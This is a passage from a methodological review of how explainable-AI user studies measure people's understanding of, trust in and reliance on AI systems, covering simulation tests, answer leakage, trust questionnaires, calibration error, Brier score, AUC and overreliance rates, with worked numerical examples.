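Taking the test did not lower average self-rated understanding in either group, but seeing the score lowered it in both. The crowdworkers answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, while random guessing would give 1.86. Participants had learned something about the AI, but much less than they thought. Ratings also fell in both groups after people wrote out their understanding, but the drop was significant only in the moderated group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with about 7 for the crowdworkers.

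The study doesn't show that the explanations caused the illusion. The crowdworkers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so Chromik and colleagues can't say whether the explanations made people's predictions better or worse. Someone who has just learned that she got three out of eight will probably lower her rating, whatever she understood before. Still, if the study had stopped after the second rating, it would have reported that explanations significantly improve understanding. Fluent text may raise such ratings further, whether or not readers learn anything from it.

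### Quizzes about the system

Quiz questions have correct answers, so researchers can score the percentage that participants get right. They might ask which details the AI uses, or which of them matters most. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people answer a multiple-choice question about how many features (pieces of input, such as the size of an apartment) their model used before they could continue. This is a reasonable check that people have read the instructions, but it tests little else. Open questions test understanding in more depth. Chromik and colleagues, for example, asked for 50 to 100 words on how the AI makes its predictions. Scoring such answers takes judgement, though, and two raters may disagree.

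The main weakness of quizzes is that people can know the parts of a system without knowing how they combine. Six of Chromik and colleagues' participants thought aloud while exploring the explanations. All six realised that the details interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how strongly. Some remembered a rule of thumb, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, but missed that another detail, such as gender, also mattered. They could have named every feature in a quiz and still misjudged the next applicant. According to Rozenblit and Keil, people come to believe they understand how a system works partly because they can name its parts.

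Quizzes also tend to reward participants for just reading what is on the screen. If participants can see a heat map when they are asked which region it highlights, a correct answer shows only that they looked at it.

### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and predicts the AI's output. If the output is a category, her score is the percentage of correct predictions. If it is a number, researchers usually average |*m* − *u*|, the distance between the model's prediction *m* and her guess *u*.

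User studies normally require only a correct prediction of the model's output and do not establish how the participant arrived at it. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) sets a stricter standard, under which a model is simulatable only if a person can reason through its entire decision process. This is feasible only for models with few features and simple relationships.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,250 people in the US estimate the prices of New York apartments. Participants in four arms had help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. A fifth arm had no model. For ordinary apartments, all four versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference between those arms came from how the model was presented.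 Participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

Participants who saw two features and their weights had by far the smallest simulation error (P < 0.001). Those who saw eight features and their weights had the largest, so showing people how a model works can make the model's predictions harder to guess if there is too much to take in.

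Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so following it more closely would have helped them. But participants with the simple, visible model deviated from its predictions about as much as those with the complex, hidden one (P = 0.5).

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predictions were far too high. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't (P = 0.003). For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights didn't significantly change how closely people followed the model, but it made their price estimates less accurate. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to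 a tenth gave much the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that visible weights cause information overload, so people busy reading them may not notice an apartment's odd layout. A later experiment supports this: when a note on the screen pointed out the unusual layouts, the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. The evidence on errors is narrow because it comes from two apartments with the same kind of mistake, but the effect recurred often enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

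### Answer leakage

Participants who were shown two weights could work out the model's prediction with a calculator. This is acceptable because the same formula works for every apartment, but an explanation that reveals the output for a single case would be a problem.

Answer leakage occurs when participants have to predict an AI's output while looking at an explanation that reveals it. Explanations can then score well just by stating the output clearly. For example, a participant might have to predict whether an AI will classify a film review as positive while looking at a LIME explanation that lists the influential words with their weights and the predicted probability that the review is positive. She can read the answer off the screen and score 100% without learning anything that would help with the next review. Removing the probability doesn't fully solve the problem, because a list of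 words that all count towards "positive" also gives the output away. In a medical task, so does a paragraph arguing for one diagnosis.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study by Treviso and Martins in which people successfully predicted a model's output from the explanation alone when given some kinds of feature attribution. A test like this measures how well an explanation communicates the output. If it were used to measure comprehension, the scores would depend almost entirely on how much the explanation reveals about the output, rather than on how well people understand the model.

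In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found three earlier studies that had explained and tested the same cases. Their forward test is the standard correction. Participants first studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs, then put the examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. The cases they had to predict never came with explanations, so participants could improve only by learning something that carried over from the examples.

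Hase and Bansal combined this with three other precautions:

- They compared each person's predictions with her own baseline from unexplained examples.
- They balanced the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. If a model is right 80% of the time, a participant who ignores it and simply gives the true answer will "predict" 80% of its outputs. With balanced cases, this strategy scores 50%.
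- They required a prediction for every case. If people can skip the cases they feel unsure about, an explanation that applies to only a few cases can look very accurate.

The participants were 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics, who worked on film reviews (text) or on census records from which a model predicted income (tabular data). Besides LIME, the study tested Anchor, which gives a short rule that is usually enough to produce the output; Prototype, which shows the most similar known case; Decision Boundary, which edits the input step by step until the output flips; and a composite of all four methods. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. It counts each response twice, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

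| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

\* P < 0.05

Once leakage was removed, most of the methods had no clear benefit. But the 95% confidence intervals extend about 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so this is weak evidence that the methods don't work. The two significant results are also uncertain, because twenty comparisons would produce one p-value below 0.05 on average even if no explanation had any effect.

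Some of the improvement between the two rounds of predictions could have come from practice, because by the second round people had also studied the 16 examples twice and seen every test case before. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, arguing that nothing else changed between rounds. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

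The participants also rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. On the text data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to whether an explanation helped. The composite was among the highest-rated explanations in both domains but did not clearly improve predictions in either.

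Separating the explained examples from the test cases requires participants to remember what they learned. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they found this difficult, so a low score could reflect poor memory rather than poor comprehension. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* alternated between training and testing to reduce this problem. The information transfer rate, a measure of audit efficiency, is also based on people's predictions of the AI's output, so leakage can inflate it in the same way.

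### Predicting the effect of a change

Counterfactual simulation puts less strain on memory. The participant sees an input, the AI's output and the explanation, all of which stay on the screen while they predict the output for an edited version of the input. Since the explanation belongs to the original case, it can't just contain the answer for the edited one. Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that half of them changed the output, so a participant who always predicts no change scores only 50%. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people to make an edit that would flip the output, but predictions are easier to collect on a large scale.

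This test can expose explanations that sound informative but cover only the case at hand. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. It classified an edited version, with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and a few other changes, as negative. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted this after people had seen explanations, and none of the methods improved on the baseline. Under the Anchor rule, the word "bittersweet" was enough to make the review positive, but the rule didn't cover reviews without that word. LIME gave very small weights to the words that had changed, so anyone who trusted it would have expected the output to stay the same.

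This measure of comprehension depends heavily on how the inputs are edited. Hase and Bansal's algorithm often produced sentences that would be unnatural in a film review. They argue that a model has to handle strange inputs too. That is a fair defence if the aim is to understand all of the model's behaviour, but someone who uses the model on ordinary reviews may not care how it handles strange ones.

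### Predicting a language model from its explanations

If a language model answers that a cheetah could not outrun a car and explains why, a reader who understands its reasoning should be able to predict its answer about a sports car. Researchers have used this idea since 2023 to test whether people can learn anything about models' behaviour from the models' explanations of their own answers.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes/no questions that need some background knowledge. People saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. They were explicitly told to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. The study used 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each. Two language models of different strength did a similar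 task as judges.

Explanations improved the predictions of both people and judges. The weaker judge gained 30 percentage points from step-by-step reasoning and 32 from justifications that the model wrote after answering. The stronger judge could already predict the model fairly well, so it had less room to improve and gained 15 and 16 points. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after answering made little difference.

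The judges' gains probably overstate how much they learned. On one type of follow-up, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than chance. Hong and Roth also report how often the judges guessed at all, so it seems that declining to guess counts as a wrong answer. If so, some of the improvement may come from the judges guessing more often when they had an explanation. Requiring a prediction every time, as Hase and Bansal do, would prevent this.

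The gains also depended on how the follow-up differed from the original question. Replacing a key word with a related one usually produced the largest gain for the weaker judge, while changing a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", produced one of the largest for the stronger judge. When the follow-up only added background facts, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. The choice of follow-ups can therefore make the same explanation look more or less useful.

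Results for other tasks are mixed. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test from yes/no answers to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but had much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. They suggest that the test suits tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. This seems plausible, since an explanation of how a model picks out the main points of one article should apply to the next, while its reason for recommending one drug may not help people predict what it would suggest for another illness.

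Two studies that replaced human participants with language models disagree more sharply. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations helped a second model predict their answers to related cases, for every model tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models, with five models making the predictions. It also trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the output, and these were often wrong.

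The difference may come from the cases each paper used. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used real data, such as records from a heart disease dataset, where an explanation can point to a measurement that recurs in the next record. *Would this change your answer?* looked at mistakes and odd behaviour in response to open-ended prompts, which are harder to explain and probably matter more to someone checking an AI. It isn't clear whether human readers would respond like the weaker predictors or the stronger ones.

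### Predicting where the AI will fail

In the most demanding test, the participant predicts whether the AI will get a case right before she sees its output. She has to know both what the AI will output and what the correct answer is. A low score is therefore ambiguous, because a lay person might understand a diagnostic AI quite well and still not know enough medicine to foresee its mistakes.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to score this test. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a participant who always predicts success scores 80% and foresees no failures. A better measure is the share of failures that participants foresee, reported alongside the share of correct outputs that they wrongly expect to be failures.

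Few studies have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* cites one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who asked people to predict the answers and failures of a model that answers questions about images. Highlighting the parts of the image that the model relied on did not improve people's predictions.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) provides some further evidence, although it describes its task as forward simulation. Its 183 participants saw photographs of 24 meals and predicted whether an AI would judge that fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The explanation was either four pictures of plates that the AI considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants also saw the true fat content, so they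 only had to work out when the AI would get the answer wrong, which it did on six of the 24 meals.

Participants correctly predicted 64% of the AI's decisions. They would have scored 75% if they had ignored the explanations and given the true answer every time. They foresaw 40% of the AI's errors when the explanations showed similar plates and 41% when the explanations listed ingredients. The overall score implies that they predicted about 72% of the AI's correct decisions and wrongly expected an error in the remaining 28% or so.

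### Whether prediction matters in practice

Amarasinghe and colleagues object that people rarely have to predict a model's output in their work. A fraud analyst reviewing a payment, for example, already has the risk score. The researchers doubt that being able to predict the score is either necessary or sufficient for using it to make better decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with the same meals. This time 102 people decided for themselves whether each meal was over the fat threshold, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the study.

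| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: AI decisions predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Simulation: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real decisions: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Showing people similar plates made them much better at overruling the AI's mistakes (P = 0.01), but the simulation scores did not predict this. The ratings were misleading. People who made real decisions gave higher trust ratings to the AI that listed ingredients, although it led them into more errors, and they thought they understood both AIs equally well.

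The results of the two tasks conflict only on the AI's errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in either task. If the errors were arranged as in the simulation task, each participant saw only three errors with each kind of explanation. Comparing two explanations also can't establish how well simulation scores predict decisions in general. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, and the findings on apartment prices point in the same direction.

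Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can make their own decision by simply accepting the AI's answer. In a further study, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the simulation task, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations.

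Simulation has some practical advantages as a measure of comprehension, though it can't replace measuring decisions. Researchers can get the correct answers by running the model, so they don't need an expert panel. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) connects simulation with the broader aim of learning when a model is likely to be right and what limitations or biases it has.

Simulation can also catch false explanations that a decision task would miss. The random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system help people decide which outputs to accept, so they would count as a success in a study that measured only decisions. The same highlights would fail a test in which participants had to predict what the system would do after someone deleted the highlighted words.

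People must also make some decisions before the AI produces any output. For example, a hospital that wants to let an AI read some scans without a radiologist has to choose which kinds of scan to give it. Nobody will see the answers in time to reject them, so the choice depends on predicting where the system will go wrong.

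## Measuring trust through ratings and confidence judgments

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. The questions are usually about the system as a whole. Some researchers instead ask participants how likely the AI is to be right on each case, which takes longer but gives answers they can check against the AI's results.

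### The standard questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the most widely used trust questionnaire in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and published it in a journal in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Many researchers reverse the ratings of the five distrust statements, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 into one trust score.

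The questionnaire became standard with little testing. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, expert reviewers found that it met 6 of their 13 criteria. The journal article doesn't define trust or report any test of reliability or validity. Jian and co-authors had people respond to single words, then turned the words into statements without explaining how or reporting whether they tested the statements.

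Scharowski and colleagues tested a trust questionnaire on 1,485 US residents, who each watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one behaving well and the other badly. The badly behaved chatbot, for example, claimed that the sky is brown. Participants' answers were consistent across the trust items and across the distrust items, but a single trust score fitted the data poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on one of the criteria.

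The choice of scoring method matters because averaging trust and distrust items into one score can hide the difference between mixed feelings and no opinion. On a 7-point scale, a radiologist who is confident in an AI's common diagnoses but wary of its rare ones might answer 6 to both "I am confident in the system" and "I am wary of the system". If researchers reverse the second answer and average the two, she scores 4, the same as someone who answers 4 to both because he has no opinion.

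McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found that the items form two groups, but they suspect this could be a side effect of mixing positive and negative wording, and they consider the single score valid. In their first two experiments, 540 people read descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly, or that treated users fairly or unfairly. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better systems. This is a fairly easy test for a trust scale to pass, as is distinguishing a good chatbot from one that says the sky is brown. In a study of explanations, every arm usually has the same AI, so differences in trust are likely to be much smaller.

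Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original questionnaire skews towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. If the skew is the same in every arm of a study, it doesn't affect comparisons between arms, but researchers still can't conclude that participants trusted a system just because the average score was above the midpoint. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the questionnaire's wording, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few of them check whether it still measures the same thing.

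Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, offer two five-point questionnaires for studies of explanations. The explanation satisfaction scale measures whether people feel they understand the system. Its seven items cover, for instance, whether the explanation has enough detail and seems complete. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is flawed. Chromik and colleagues found the same problem with self-rated understanding.

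Their trust scale has eight items, such as "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable". Most come from an earlier questionnaire with good reliability, but this doesn't guarantee that the new selection is equally reliable, or that it is valid. Some items are also odd measures of trust. One is about whether the tool works quickly, which it could do while being wrong. Another is about whether people can count on it "to be correct all the time". Someone who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time should disagree, so knowing its accuracy lowers her trust score.

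### What one overall rating can't show

A trust rating is not an estimate of an AI's accuracy, so a rating that seems to match the accuracy doesn't show that trust is calibrated. Suppose participants give an average trust rating of 5.6 out of 7 to an AI that is right 80% of the time. Dividing 5.6 by 7 gives 80%, but counting the lowest possible rating, 1, as 0% and 7 as 100% gives 77%. Two participants could also both know that the AI is right 80% of the time and still rate it differently. One may rate it 7 because she expected much worse, and the other may rate it 3 because he thinks a medical device should be right 99% of the time.

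Comparing ratings between study arms shows whether trust changed, but not whether it is at the right level. If an explanation raises the average rating from 4.8 to 5.6, people trust the AI more, but their trust may have been too low before or may be too high now. Researchers can also vary the AI's accuracy. If ratings rise with accuracy, as they did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, people have noticed the difference, but they may still trust both the better and the worse AI too much.

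An overall rating also can't show which outputs a person trusts. Hoffman and colleagues criticise the idea of calibration for assuming that trust is a single state that settles towards one ideal value. People can be right to trust a system for some tasks and distrust it for others.

### Asking about each answer

The alternative is to show people one of the AI's answers and ask how likely it is to be correct, from 0% to 100%. This puts their trust on the same scale as the AI's accuracy, so researchers can check, for example, whether the AI is right on 80% of the answers that a person rates as 80% likely to be correct.

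The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups judgments by stated probability, finds the gap between stated probability and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average stated probability − share of answers that are correct|

Here *n* is the number of judgments in a group and *N* is the total. A score of 0 is perfect. The Brier score needs no groups. It takes the difference between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squares:

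Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist judges ten AI diagnoses, six of which are right. She gives five of the ten a 90% chance of being right and the other five a 60% chance.

| Stated probability | Diagnoses | Right | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 10 points | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
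| 60% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 20 points | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

Her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Her Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225.

A second radiologist gives each of the ten diagnoses a 60% chance of being right. Since six of them are right, her calibration error is 0, but she can't tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. Researchers measure this ability, called discrimination, with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers a person rates above it against the share of wrong answers rated above it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

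Pairing each of the six right diagnoses with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The first radiologist rated the right diagnosis higher in 12 pairs, the same in 10 and lower in 2. Each tie counts as half, so her AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. The second radiologist's ratings are all ties, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 75% | 60% |
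| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The second radiologist is better calibrated, but the first one's confidence ratings would be more useful for catching errors. If the first rechecked only the five diagnoses she rated at 60%, she would review three of her four wrong ones. The second has no reason to recheck one diagnosis rather than another. The first would also be easier to help, by telling her that her estimates are 15 points too high on average.

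The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The first radiologist would have scored 0.24 if she had given 60% confidence every time. Her miscalibration adds 0.025 to this, and her ability to separate better diagnoses from worse ones subtracts 0.04, giving a score of 0.225. A low Brier score doesn't show which of the two a person is good at, so researchers should also report calibration error and AUC.

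The Brier score is a good basis for paying participants, because they do best on average by stating what they believe. If someone thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right, saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30. Paying for low calibration error would be a mistake, since anyone who knew the AI's overall accuracy could get an error close to 0 by giving that figure for every answer.

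Measuring calibration error also requires many judgments. Suppose a participant gives each of five answers an 80% chance of being right, and those chances are correct. Exactly four of the five answers will be right only 41% of the time. In all other cases, the participant's confidence will seem to be off by at least 20 points. Researchers can pool judgments from many people to reduce this noise, but then one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence.

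### Confidence in language models' answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used these measures to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions.

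For the multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer relative to the other options. For trivia, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. Participants did not see these probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues compared how well people's confidence in a model's answers matched the model's accuracy with how well the model's own confidence did. They call the difference the calibration gap. People's calibration error was much higher than the model's for all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

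The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

| | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to people.

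The discrimination gap is better evidence than the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who knew that a model usually does better than this would look overconfident. AUC avoids this problem because it compares right answers with wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. However, it still depends on what participants know, and most had no expertise in the multiple-choice topics. When they answered the questions themselves after seeing GPT-3.5's answers, they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model. Experts who could check the explanations would probably discriminate better.

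A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each answer came with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were much more confident in an answer when the statement was "sure". They were also more confident with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still with a long one.

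The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a Bayes factor of 0.23 gave moderate evidence of no difference. The researchers balanced the explanation styles across questions, so the extra confidence came from the text rather than from easier questions. A study that measured only average trust would have recorded this extra confidence as an improvement.

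Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's answers included "I am not sure" only when its internal confidence was low. They reanalysed the second experiment, keeping only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps shrank. This is promising, but no participant used a system that worked this way. With a real one, people might learn that the wording is informative and pay more attention to it, or they might stop noticing it after a while.

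### What affects people's confidence

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about an AI's limitations improves trust calibration. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses in advance. The 418 participants in the UK each judged 15 cases in which an AI assessed a skin lesion as melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. For each case, they saw the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the AI, and a heat map, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

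Participants received one of five versions of the instructions. One had no example predictions, while the most detailed had examples and a warning that small changes to a photo, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction. Participants also received one of five packages of 15 cases, which differed in how well the AI did. Ventura and colleagues expected the warning to produce the best calibration, and expected calibration to improve with experience.

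Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and several measures of the AI's performance. On average, the package of cases people saw explained 31% of the variance in the calibration of trust ratings and 33% for accuracy estimates. The instructions explained only about another 3%. The researchers conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they are told beforehand.

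This conclusion doesn't follow, because the package also determines the AI accuracy that people's ratings are compared with. Suppose every participant says 70% for every case. Participants would be 3 points off if the AI was 67% accurate on their package, and 17 points off if it was 87% accurate. The package would then explain all of the variance in calibration, even though nobody had reacted to the cases. Much of the effect seems to have arisen this way, since the package explained only 6% to 7% of the variance in the ratings themselves. For a general trust questionnaire given afterwards, it explained 0.2% of the variance in scores but 12% of the variance in calibration.

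The evidence on the warning is also weak. People who received it trusted the predictions about 6 points *more* than those whose instructions had no examples, and their calibration differed in about half of the analyses. But they had also seen examples and more information about the scores. Comparing them with people who saw both confident and unconfident examples but no warning isolates the warning's effect, and these two groups did not differ significantly.

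Participants showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they never found out the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Ventura and colleagues also couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed over time. Their measure compares average ratings with average performance, so the radiologist who says 60% every time would also score well.

The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, which suggests that people barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. (Answering three similar questions about each case may have pushed their answers closer together.) Researchers who ask about each case can therefore probably ask only for the probability that the AI is right, which they can score against whether it was.

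### Ratings and behaviour

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' ratings of explanations with what they prescribed. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the factors that most influenced them.

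Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw no advice. With the explanation added, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour. Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.97 among senior doctors and 2.22 among doctors in training. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the AI's explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may not be a valid way to evaluate explanations with clinicians.

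The missing correlation has other possible causes. The explanations had almost no effect on the average dose, so there may have been little influence for the ratings to reflect. Closeness to the AI's dose is also an imperfect measure of influence, because some doctors would have chosen a similar dose anyway. And a doctor who learns from an explanation that the recommendation is wrong might rate the explanation as useful and move away from the AI's dose. Even so, if usefulness ratings can diverge from behaviour for these reasons, researchers can't substitute them for measurements of behaviour.

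Ratings are still worth collecting because they can show whether people would choose to use a system. The doctors in this experiment had to see the AI's doses, and the doses influenced their prescriptions. But when Nagendran and colleagues asked how likely they were to use such a system, on a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training averaged 2.55 and senior doctors 2.16. In a hospital, many of them might never open it, so it could not affect what they prescribe. Measuring reliance only in a task where everyone has to look at the advice would miss this.

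McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores strongly predicted whether people said they would use a system. Together with age, general trust in machines and similar factors, the scores explained more than 70% of the variance in intentions, and the scores were the only significant predictor in the first experiment. These results probably exaggerate how well trust scores would predict actual use, because people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about a system they had only read about, and "I would follow the system's recommendation" is similar to "I can trust the system". McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions.

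A three-item version of Jian's questionnaire asks whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. In testing, it predicted intentions about as well as the full 12-item version. It takes only a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it during a study, for example before and after the AI makes an obvious mistake.

Some studies can measure willingness to use a system directly by giving people a choice. Anthis and colleagues did this by letting participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct test of a system with explanations may be how easily its intended users can be persuaded to adopt it. That requires a ready-to-use system, so studies of early prototypes will often have to rely on ratings.

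## Measuring reliance on correct and incorrect advice

Reliance is what people do with an AI's advice, so researchers can observe it instead of asking about it. To score it, they have to choose which decisions to count, and the same behaviour can look better on one score than on another.

In an invented example, a radiologist decides whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. She answers alone first, then sees an AI's answer and may change hers. Her first answers are right on 70 scans and the AI's on 80. She then does the same with another 100 scans, which are as hard for her and for the AI as the first 100, but this time each AI answer comes with an explanation.

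| Who is right at first | Scans | Right final answers without explanation | Right final answers with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| Only the radiologist | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 81 |

She never changes an answer that the AI confirms, so the explanation can affect her answers only on the 38 scans where she and the AI disagree. Her accuracy rises from 78% to 81%.

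### Agreement, switching and overreliance

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. In the example it rises from 78% to 91%. (The starting figure is the same as her accuracy only by coincidence.) But 62 of those matches would have happened without the AI, because her first answer was already the same.

The switch rate leaves these out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person switched to its answer. The radiologist's switch rate rises from 16 of 38 (42%) to 29 of 38 (76%).

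Neither rate separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, so many studies also report overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people follow, and underreliance, the share of its right answers that they reject. The AI is wrong on 20 scans. The radiologist ends up with its wrong answer on 10 of them without the explanation and 15 with it, so her overreliance rises from 50% to 75%. Her underreliance falls from 12 of the AI's 80 right answers (15%) to 4 (5%).

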